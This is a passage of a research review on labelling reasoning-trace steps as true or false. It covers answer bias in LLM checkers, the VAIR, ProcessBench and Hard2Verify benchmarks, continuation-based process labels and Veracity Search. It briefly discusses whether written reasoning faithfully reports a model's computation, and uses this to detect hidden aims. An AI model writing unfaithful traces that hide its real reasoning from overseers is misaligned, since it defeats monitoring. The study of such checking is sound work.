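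*State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning text from reasoning tokens. Both are the same symbols, but the text is what a person reads as English, and the tokens are what the model uses in its computation. The paper proposes treating the tokens as stored results that carry a computation from one step to the next. Their role in the computation may differ from their meaning in English.

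Labeling each written step true or false evaluates the steps as an argument, but it doesn't show whether they accurately report how the model reached its answer. If the model used 38 in its calculation, the line "3 times 12 is 38" is a false claim about the pens but an accurate record of the model's mistake.

Labels can still provide indirect evidence about whether the written steps produced the answer. Suppose a trace reads "3 times 12 is 38, 6 are broken, and 38 minus 6 is 30". The last step is false because 38 minus 6 is 32. The model can't have reached 30 by correctly following its written steps, and a labeller can notice this without running an experiment. If every step is true and valid, the labels don't provide this evidence, even if the model chose its answer first.

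This limitation matters little to students and others who need a sound argument. Mathematicians don't reject a proof because its author guessed the result before proving it. For many commercial models, the argument is also all that users can assess. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces! (2025)* notes that one developer's production models show only a summary of the trace. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their reasoning models' raw traces private. When OpenAI published the reasoning behind its 2026 solution to a famous geometry problem, it released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Readers can check the mathematics in that summary, but it is poor evidence of how the model found the solution.

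The limitation is serious for anyone who wants to predict how a model will handle the next problem or find out whether it has hidden aims. They would have to combine labels with experiments to learn whether the model based its answer on the stated reasons. For example, if a correct answer follows a false step, they could correct the step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer probably depended on the error and was right by luck. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the step or repaired it.

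Truth labels should reveal more about the model when it needs its steps to find the answer. Results from Cox and colleagues and from Boppana and colleagues suggest that models need their steps more often on harder problems. Li and colleagues report some evidence against the idea that labels reveal more in such cases. In their data, the text and the activations agreed less in settings where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. But that result depends on a single planning benchmark, without which the correlation is +0.09.

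## How a correct answer misleads those who check the steps

A step label adds information to an answer check only if the labeler didn't base it on the answer. If someone marks the steps of the pens trace as true because 30 is correct, the labels repeat the answer check. People and models who check steps often know the answer, because they were given it or can work it out, and experiments show that the answer strongly affects their verdicts.

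### Eight checkers with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to find the first false step in each of their 237 physics traces. Each model checked the traces under several conditions. In some it received only the problem and the trace, and in others it also received the reference answer, which the prompt presented as either unverified or correct. Both versions of that prompt included a warning that a trace can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

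The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces that a checker flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. A checker that guesses at random or flags every trace scores 0.5.

| What the checker had | Balanced accuracy | Share of errors located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole trace, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
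| Whole trace and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole trace and a trusted answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own earlier verdict, then a trusted answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| Only the two answers, compared by a fixed rule | 0.888 | 0 |

The rule in the last row scores 0.888 without reading any steps, so even a rise as large as the one from 0.637 to 0.796 doesn't by itself show better checking of reasoning. The rule flags a trace if its answer differs from the reference answer and passes it otherwise. Of the 107 traces with an error, 83 had a wrong answer, so the rule catches 78% of them. It also passes all 130 sound traces, and its score is the average of these two rates. But it misses every error in the 24 traces that reached the correct answer.

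Most of the models' improvement seems to come from the same comparison. Giving the models the trusted answer raised the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged by 0.299 on average. On traces with a correct answer and a hidden error, the share fell by 0.083, from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% interval runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the answer may not have made the models worse at finding hidden errors, but there is no evidence that it helped. With the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although their balanced accuracies without it were 0.53 and 0.84.

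Knowing the answer helped the models locate errors, even after a correction for lucky guesses. But the share of faulty traces they flagged too late, after the true first error, also rose from 21% to 35%, perhaps because they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion. Late flags are a problem for "correct so far" labels because the false step and any later steps before the flag would count as correct.

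The models located errors best when they judged the trace first and saw the answer afterwards. After seeing it, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had initially passed, but only 18% of the traces with hidden errors that they had passed. They also withdrew some correct flags, and on traces with hidden errors they did this 19 percentage points more often than when the team simply asked them to reconsider.

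### The same trace with a different reference answer

Hidden errors may simply be harder to find than errors that lead to a wrong answer. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the eight models, keeping each trace the same and changing only the answer that the prompt presented as correct.

For 82 traces with a wrong answer, the team supplied that same wrong answer as the reference, as if a checker were told that 32 was correct after a trace wrongly concluded that 32 pens are usable. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer at all. The false reference therefore led the models to miss errors they could find unaided. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without an answer. The models passed only 2 of these when they saw the true answer, but 98 (55%) when they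 saw the false one.

For each of 50 sound traces, the team also supplied a wrong answer from another model's attempt at the same question. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the 199 newly flagged cases, the model labelled a sound step before the conclusion as false.

Stronger checkers were just as vulnerable. When the reference answer matched the trace's wrong answer, Fable 5 flagged 19% of the traces, down from 83% when it was given no reference answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%.

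*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different task, in which four models judged the values that an AI system passes to other software. Replacing the correct value in the reference text with a wrong one lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points.

### When it is reasonable to rely on the answer

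One reply is that the checkers were using good evidence, because the prompt presented the answer as correct and a correct answer makes an error in the steps less likely. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on the answer's correctness is not necessarily irrational. In their data, 45% of all traces contain an error, compared with 16% of traces with a correct answer.

A matching answer multiplies the odds of an error by about 0.22, the value of *g* when any false claim makes a trace unsound. A checker that was 80% sure of an error should then be only 47% sure, so it could reasonably withdraw its flag. A checker that was 95% sure should still be 81% sure and keep its flag.

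If every trace in a group has the correct answer, knowing the answer can't help a checker tell sound traces from faulty ones, which explains much of what the team found. In that group, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597. The models mostly became more lenient, which is a sensible response to a correct answer. Flagging a trace that contradicts a trusted answer is also sensible, because the trace must contain an error.

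But an error somewhere in a trace is no reason to call a particular sound step false, and the models could flag a trace without naming a step. The reply is also less convincing for the 98 withdrawn flags. A model that has found a false equation has direct evidence of an error, whether or not the final answer is correct, though some of these flags may have been lucky guesses.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives some evidence that models switch between sources instead of weighing them. Its judges checked whether documents were up to date, using an incomplete record. Relying on the record made them miss problems that they had caught from the texts alone. When a warning said that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of these problems again, but they also raised about as many false alarms as they had without the record. A judge that weighed the two sources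 case by case should have caught some of these problems and still raised fewer false alarms than it did from the texts alone.

Even if a checker uses the answer sensibly, its labels are hard to combine with an answer check. In the earlier example of a 20-step trace, a correct answer raised the chance that the trace was sound from 0.67 to 0.89. If the checker has already used the answer to reach 0.89, and someone then applies the answer check as if it were new evidence, they count the same evidence twice and get 0.97.

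Labels that depend on the answer also can't reveal a faulty reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the reference answers to 14 of their 79 questions. If a trace had reproduced one of the original wrong answers, a checker that trusted the reference would probably have passed it.

### Correct answers with broken reasoning

Withholding the reference answer doesn't help if the checker can solve the problem itself. To study this, Sun, Yeo and colleagues built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset described in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026). They altered sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems in four ways without changing the answers, which gave 1,001 flawed solutions.

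| Alteration | What changed | Caught by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | A model rewrote the solution to assert the answer instead of deriving it | 100% |
| Missing premise | The problem lost a fact that the solution still uses | 73% |
| Shuffled reasoning | The steps are in random order | 50% |
| Missing reasoning | The solution lost an essential step | 38% |

In the main experiment, nine models graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. As controls, they also graded 861 sound solutions with correct answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and tried to solve the original problems themselves. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

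The models did much worse on VAIR. OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4%. Three process reward models had similar trouble. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those in VAIR.

The team also tested 195 people in the United States on grade-school problems, with the same grading instructions. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems. They caught 74.5% of the VAIR flaws and 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, so a correct answer seems to mislead people a little too.

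Sun and colleagues emphasise that grading falls short of solving by 6 percentage points for people, at least 11 for Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5. This comparison favours people partly because they made more mistakes when solving. Fable 5 graded better than people did. It caught more of the flaws and wrongly marked down fewer sound solutions, even though its problems were harder on average.

### Evidence from inside the graders

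Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to "answer confirmation bias". They suggest that a model solves the problem, compares its answer with the given one, and, if the two match, misses or justifies the flaws in the reasoning.

The graders' written reasoning gives some support for this. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified this reasoning by whether the grader first solved the problem itself and how it treated the flaw. On many VAIR solutions, the graders solved the problem first. They often missed the flaw or invented a justification for it, but rarely did so when the answer was wrong. These classifications are only a rough guide, since they matched a human annotator's about three quarters of the time.

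The team then studied four open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. They trained a probe to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound, using only solutions that the model had graded correctly. For one model, GPT-oss-20B, the probe's accuracy reached 89% on similar solutions but was below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had passed. The team also ran a second set of probes while the model was grading. On flawed solutions that the model went on to pass, these probes' estimate of the chance that the reasoning was sound rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8.

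These results are weaker than they look because the true label always matched the model's verdict in the training examples, so the probes may have learned to predict the verdict. If so, they would misclassify the flawed solutions that the model passed, whether or not the model had detected the flaw.

The researchers also used activation patching to test whether the answer influences the verdict. They took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct and added 1 to each final answer. They then copied the activations for this wrong answer into the model while it graded the original solution. The verdict changed to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

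So the answer does affect the verdict. But this doesn't show that a correct answer stops the model from detecting flawed reasoning, because a wrong answer is by itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one of the team's examples, a patched model rejects a circular solution because the coefficient in its answer should be 21 instead of 22, without mentioning the circularity. Removing the answer would be a better test.

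### Whether shuffled and omitted steps are errors

None of the four alterations deliberately inserts a false calculation, so what VAIR shows depends on what counts as a flaw.

Every step in a shuffled solution can be true. One solution calculates how much of a 52-hour show Jake has left to watch on Friday. It starts with 22 + 11 = 33 hours and only later explains where 22 and 11 come from. Lee and Hockenmaier would call this incoherent, because no earlier step supplies those numbers. But both numbers follow from the problem, so a labeller who checked only whether each step is true would find no error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 described the order as "not ideal" but gave the solution full marks.

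People can also disagree about whether an omitted step is an error. In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution goes from the 40 miles left after the first stop to the 25 miles between stops without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. Yeadon and colleagues would not count this as an error, because nothing in it is false. Participants in the VAIR study caught missing steps only about half the time, so many of them may not have seen these as flaws either.

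Even one of the circular solutions is partly defensible. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses invented principles to assert that he has 20 trucks, but it also includes the statement that 20 plus its double makes 60. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks for that reasoning. Sun and colleagues object that the equation Astra credited never appears in the solution, but the statement does show that 20 satisfies the conditions.

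The grading instructions settle some of these cases with examples. A shuffled solution gets a score of 1 and one with a missing premise gets 0, so models that gave such solutions full marks failed to apply an explicit standard. The instructions include no example of an otherwise sound solution with a missing step, but they do list "logical leaps" as an error. The experiments on activations used shorter instructions that didn't mention the order of the steps.

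In those experiments, GPT-oss-20B rejected 23% of the shuffled solutions, but a probe trained on all the groups identified 84% of them as flawed. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detected the problem but accepted the solutions anyway because the answer was correct. Another possibility is that the model detected the shuffled order but did not classify it as a mathematical error.

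Missing premises are the clearest test, because the solution relies on a fact the problem doesn't state. GPT-oss-20B rejected 68% of these solutions and the probe identified 66%, which suggests that the model failed to notice the flaw in the others. VAIR therefore gives good evidence that models often don't enforce a strict standard of argument when the answer is correct, but weaker evidence about whether they overlook false statements.

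### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, is a widely used test of how well models find errors in other models' solutions. At least three experts looked for the first error in each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Among solutions with correct answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two collections of Olympiad-level problems.

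The experts saw reference solutions, because without them even people with doctoral-level training hesitated over the harder problems. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* also had official solutions. Seeing the reference solutions may have made the experts more lenient towards solutions with correct answers, but neither study compared labels made with and without references.

ProcessBench is now too easy to rank the best checkers. Its solutions came from older, weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that most reasoning models can tell very reliably whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged 96.2% of the solutions correctly without seeing the answers. To reach that score, it must have caught at least 70% of the 521 solutions that have a correct answer but contain an error. The eight physics checkers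 caught only about half of the hidden errors.

Giving checkers the answer also made little difference on ProcessBench. For locating errors exactly, gpt-oss-120b scored 78.8 with the answer and 80.3 without it, probably because it could solve most of the problems itself. But on a harder set that Wu and colleagues built, the answer raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 64.7 to 71.2. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, compared four models with and without the answer on PRMBench, a dataset of solutions with inserted errors. They found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a negligible one in the other.

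*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores on ProcessBench. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.8, while a small model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 83.0.

Hard2Verify, released in October 2025, is more demanding. Its 200 solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended response, so there is often no short answer to check. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. They counted a step as incorrect if it was false or inadequately supported. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no incorrect step.

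GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps and 70.6% on locating the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised reward model, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but scored only 37.3 here on the same kind of task. The weaker checkers failed mainly because they marked almost every step as correct. One accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single value.

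The benchmark still seems hard for newer models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report balanced accuracies for judging whether a whole solution is correct of 86.0% for Fable 5.1, 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.0% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5 scored 89.7% in the original study, but the instructions were different, so the newer models aren't necessarily worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also found that 20 leading models agreed with expert grades less closely than experts do on proofs with inserted errors.

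### Whether good solvers are good graders

Hard2Verify concludes that checking tends to be easier than solving, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, but its comparison sets a very low bar for checking. Three models checked their own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps they labelled correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. If 60% of a model's steps are correct, it can get 60% of its labels right by marking every step as correct. Catching a single error without rejecting any correct step then makes checking look easier than solving.

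Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested whether models grade solutions better on problems they can solve. On MATH problems from ProcessBench, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it hadn't. GPT-4 showed a similar difference.

This doesn't show that solving a problem helps a model to grade it. Both models located the first error in at most 10% of the faulty solutions, so nearly all their correct assessments were of solutions with no error. Easy problems are more likely to have error-free solutions, and models are also more likely to solve easy problems, so difficulty alone could explain the result. The 10% figure may also be too low. ProcessBench numbers its steps from zero, so a model that counted from one would lose marks for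 errors it had found. In one example, GPT-4 described the same mistake as the human annotator but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2.

A training experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve problems, rewarding correct answers, and others to check solutions, rewarding matches with the human step labels in PRM800K.

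| Training | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.3 | 37.1 |
| Solving problems | 71.2 | 33.6 |
| Checking steps | 83.0 | 63.1 |

Training the model to solve problems didn't improve its checking, but training it with step labels did. This fits Sun and colleagues' suspicion, which they did not test, that rewarding models for their answers leaves them poor at judging reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required output format, since unreadable responses counted as wrong. A larger model might respond differently.

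## Step labels made without human annotators

Human step labels take a lot of work to collect, and even experts often disagree about where an error is. A language model can label the steps instead, but a known answer can bias its labels, and its instructions may require it to judge more than truth. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, count an accurate step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort.

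Other methods try to base the labels on stronger evidence than a model's judgment. They check how often continuations of a trace reach the right answer, how well a set of labels fits a known answer, or whether a proof checker accepts a step. Not all of these methods measure whether a step is true.

### Scoring a step by its continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut the solution off after the step and have a model, the completer, write several continuations. The step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Its "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach it. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, using eight continuations per step.

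Suppose a completer receives the pens problem and the false step "3 times 12 is 38". In five of eight continuations, it corrects 38 to 36 and answers 30. In the other three, it subtracts 6 from 38 and answers 32. The false step gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1.

A true step can be labeled 0. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime, and its trace begins "It isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7". This is true but makes little progress, because the smallest factor is 83 and a model that keeps trying primes in order needs 19 more divisions to reach it. If all eight continuations stop early and answer that 8,051 is prime, the step's label is 0. A trace that begins with 8,051 = 90² − 7² reaches 83 × 97 in one more line.

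More continuations don't solve the problem. If each one succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 from *N* continuations is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*

If the completer has a probability *q* = 0.1 of reaching the correct answer from a step, the chance that at least one continuation reaches it is 34% for 4 continuations, 57% for 8 and 97% for 32. These chances are the same whether the step is false and the completer repairs it a tenth of the time, or the step is true but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only a tenth of the time. Sampling more continuations gives a better estimate of *q* but doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

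*Math-Shepherd* compared its hard labels with manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations per step, the hard labels from its largest completer matched 86% of the manual ones. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the paper attributes to false steps labelled 1. The labels were also much worse when the completer hadn't been trained on the questions, so they depended partly on what it had seen before.

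Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but are noisy. If *q* is 0.5, the standard deviation of a soft label from eight continuations is about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that reward models can overfit to this noise and should learn from the count of successes instead of treating the observed share as the true probability.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that labels steps without testing each one. It tests the midpoint of a solution first. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the algorithm looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It then repeats the test on that half, so a 16-step solution takes 4 tests instead of 16. The team collected 1.5 million labels this way. A reward model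 trained on them, combined with voting over many solutions, raised Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%.

The search assumes that the labels change from 1 to 0 and then stay at 0. Errors that cancel can break this pattern. A completer that never corrects mistakes would answer 32 after "3 times 12 is 38", but 30 after the further step "8 are broken". The labels would then go from 0 back to 1.

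*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests individual steps only in solutions with wrong answers. If a model usually solves a question, its correct solutions go into the training data with every step marked correct. The team skips testing these solutions because it found few errors in them, and because testing each step of a ten-step solution with eight continuations would take 80 continuations. But the pens trace would then enter the data as (1,1,1), with all three steps marked correct.

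### How far continuation labels are from truth

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, uses "value model" for a model that predicts future success and "process reward model" only for one that judges the current step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers call both kinds "process reward models."

The Qwen team trained the same small model on labels from different sources. They then measured how well it located errors on ProcessBench and how often it picked a correct answer from eight solutions.

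| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Score for locating errors | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's verdicts (the same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors but among the worst for picking answers. The differences in the last column are small, however, and a plain majority vote did better than all four, at 66.2%. Answer accuracy alone would give no reason to pay for human labels.

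The gap is widest for solutions that reach a correct answer despite an error. ProcessBench has 521 of these. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in about 19 of them, and the model trained on PRM800K found it in about 174. These counts are estimates from the percentages that *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives for each collection. The paper's own averages, 3.8% and 38.2%, weight the collections equally, though one has 7 such solutions and another has 259.

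Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human ones from PRM800K. Across seven completers, the hard labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers did no better. Marking every step correct might have matched the human labels as often, since 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, though that share may differ in the subset they used.

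They try to remove the credit that false steps get from later repairs. A language model reads each successful continuation, and those that explicitly correct the step no longer count as successes for it. In the pens example, this would eliminate all five successes and lower the label to 0. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. The filter can still miss a continuation that silently uses 36, or one that reaches 30 through a second error, because neither contains an explicit correction.

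Ding and colleagues address the opposite problem, in which a weak model fails to reach the correct answer even after a true step. They divide the model's success rate after the step by its success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a question half the time from scratch and half the time after a certain step, the step gets a score of 1 instead of 0.5. Combining this method with more tolerant labels near the suspected error raised a reward model's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. The method still gives a false step a score of 1 if the model always corrects the error and reaches the right answer.

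Another option is to reward progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an earlier method that also credits a step for how much it raises the chance of success compared with the previous step. But a false step such as "8 are broken" can earn this credit by cancelling an earlier error.

The Qwen team responded by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and a language model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A model trained on a larger filtered set found the error in about 290 of the 521 solutions with correct answers, far more than the model trained on human labels, but it also had over five times as many training solutions. Part of the improvement probably comes from the added judge, which reads the step itself instead of only counting successful continuations.

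Some developers want to give credit when a trace corrects an earlier mistake. Under Wu and colleagues' checking instructions, a step counts as correct if the trace later revises it accurately and reasonably, so a step labeled "correct" may itself be false.

### Separating what a step says from whether it is true

In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (ICLR 2026), Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) observe that a model usually treats its own trace as true once it has written it. They leave the text of the trace unchanged, give each step a hidden label (1 for true, 0 for false), and look for the labels that best fit the correct answer.

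Let *x* be the problem, *z* the trace, *v* the list of labels and *y* the answer. The model of how they relate is

P(*v*, *y* | *x*, *z*) = P(*v* | *x*, *z*) P(*y* | *x*, *z*, *v*)

The first factor is the probability of the labels given the problem and the trace. The second is the probability of the answer given the problem, the trace and the labels. A language model provides both, because it assigns a probability to any text, including one that lists the steps, their labels and the answer in that order.

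If the correct answer *y*\* is known, the labels with the highest joint probability R(*v*) = P(*v*, *y*\* | *x*, *z*) are also the most probable labels given that answer. Trying every possibility is practical only for short traces, since 7 steps have 128 possible lists of labels and 20 steps have more than a million. Kim and colleagues therefore use a method called Veracity Search:

1. Choose starting labels one step at a time, taking whichever value gives the higher score.
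2. Pick a step at random and flip its label, which turns *v* into *v*′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, [R(*v*′)/R(*v*)]^β), or else keep the old labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 200 times.

The search always accepts a better list of labels. It sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape from lists that no single flip can improve. Because β rises during the search, moves to worse lists become rarer.

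For a small example, suppose a wooden box in a shop holds only gel pens, and all gel pens in the shop are blue. Is a pen from the box blue? The correct answer is yes. A trace reads:

1. The box is made of metal.
2. The pen isn't a gel pen.
3. All gel pens in the shop are blue.

The true labels are (0,0,1). Suppose the model gives the three steps independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of being true. Suppose also that it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 if the labels mark step 2 false and step 3 true, and 0.2 otherwise.

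| Labels | Probability of the labels | Probability of "yes" given the labels | Product, R(*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0.486 | 0.95 if step 2 were false, so 0.20 | 0.097 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.324 | 0.95 | 0.308 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.034 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.036 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) together | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

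Before the model is given the answer, the most probable labels are (1,1,1). If the search starts there and proposes flipping step 2, it accepts, because the flip raises R from 0.097 to 0.308. It would accept the reverse flip about 32% of the time with β = 1, but only about once in 100,000 tries with β = 10. Across all possible labels, the answer raises the probability that step 2 is false from 0.40 to 0.74.

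Veracity Search needs the correct answer, which people usually don't have when they use a model. Kim and colleagues therefore fine-tune a language model to predict the search's labels from the problem and the trace alone. They call this amortized veracity inference because searching during training removes the need to search on each new problem.

### How well the labels match

The team tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They corrupted about half of the steps in sound reasoning traces, negating statements in logic and commonsense questions and changing numbers in arithmetic. Similarity is the share of steps labeled correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The comparison methods asked the same models for labels, also with the correct answer in the prompt.

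| Task | Veracity Search | Best direct method for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (ProntoQA) | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Commonsense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.70 |

On logic problems, the trained predictor did about as well without the answer. After training on 5,000 problems that needed four deductions, it scored about 0.96 on problems that needed three or five, with the larger of two models.

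Arithmetic is harder partly because labeling a step "false" doesn't give the right number. In a logic problem, if "the pen isn't a gel pen" is false, then the pen is a gel pen, but if "3 times 12 is 38" is false, finding the right answer still requires redoing the multiplication.

This also affects how useful the labels are for correcting traces. When the team corrupted three-deduction logic traces, one model answered 54% of the questions correctly. After the team negated the statements that the trained predictor had labeled false, the model answered 87% correctly. But that test favors the method, since negating a negated statement restores the original. On model-written traces, the same kind of correction raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 73.0%, and using labels from direct prompting lowered it to 69.7%. On commonsense questions, using the predictor's labels to help a model revise its own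 reasoning raised accuracy only from 74.1% to 75.6%.

The artificial errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Some of the printed examples contain phrases such as "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", or statements that begin with "Not true:". The direct methods were given the same odd wording and still did badly, so the wording can't explain the whole advantage. In a test on natural errors, Veracity Search scored 0.92 in logic and 0.86 in commonsense, against 0.74 and 0.59 for direct prompting. Another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the "true" labels for that test, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1, which may be wrong.

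### Why harmless errors are the hardest to find

In the example with the gel pens, the search settles on (1,0,1), which still marks "the box is made of metal" as true. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. For the label *vᵢ* of a single step,

P(*vᵢ* | *y*, *x*, *z*) = P(*vᵢ* | *x*, *z*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*, *vᵢ*) / P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

If the answer doesn't depend on the label, P(*y* | *x*, *z*, *vᵢ*) equals P(*y* | *x*, *z*). The fraction is then 1, so knowing the answer doesn't change the probability of the label. The model gave the claim about the metal box a 0.9 chance of being true before it was given the answer, and the chance stays at 0.9 afterwards. The search can find this error only if the model had already assigned the claim a low probability of being true.

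A model can still detect a harmless error indirectly if it treats errors as correlated. For example, if it assigns a higher probability to a misreading of the box when the trace also misreads the pens, evidence against step 2 also counts against step 1. That evidence depends on the correlation between errors, not on any information about the box in the answer.

Two of the three arithmetic examples in Kim and colleagues' paper fit this pattern. In one, a robe needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The corrupted first step gives the number of blue bolts as 1, but a later step correctly adds 2 and 1. Veracity Search misses the false first step and catches a false total at the end. In the other, a purchase price of $80,000 is changed to $80,001, but the total investment a few lines later is still right. Veracity Search misses the false price. Since the team changed numbers without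 carrying the changes forward, the arithmetic data probably contains many such errors, which may help explain the lower scores.

This is a serious limitation for finding errors that an answer check misses. Of the 24 false steps Yeadon and colleagues found behind correct physics answers, 15 were not used in the final argument. The trained predictor has the same weakness because it learns from the search's labels. For a harmless step, those labels mostly match what the model would have guessed without the answer.

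Errors that cancel are difficult for another reason. Suppose a model reaches 30 in the pens problem when both false numbers are labelled true, because it follows the written subtraction, and also when both are labelled false, because it recalculates. When only one is labelled false, it gets 28 or 32. The labels (1,1,1) and (0,0,1) then explain the answer equally well, but a search that flips one label at a time can only get from one to the other through labels that explain it badly. Kim and colleagues also tried flipping up to three neighbouring labels at once, which barely changed the results, but they hadn't created errors that cancel.

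*The Weakest Link Tells It All* infers step labels from answers under a stricter assumption, that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that this assumption fails when a model goes back and corrects itself, and proposes representing such reasoning as a graph in which the model can change or delete steps. The graph would help with abandoned steps, but not with false remarks that stay in the trace or errors that cancel each other out.

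### Checking a step in a proof language

In a proof language such as Lean, every statement has an exact meaning, and a small program checks that each inference follows fixed rules. A person or a model translates a step into the language and then looks for a proof. For example, "3 times 12 is 38" becomes 3 × 12 = 38, which the checker can refute by calculation, and "38 minus 8 is 30" becomes 38 − 8 = 30, which it can prove.

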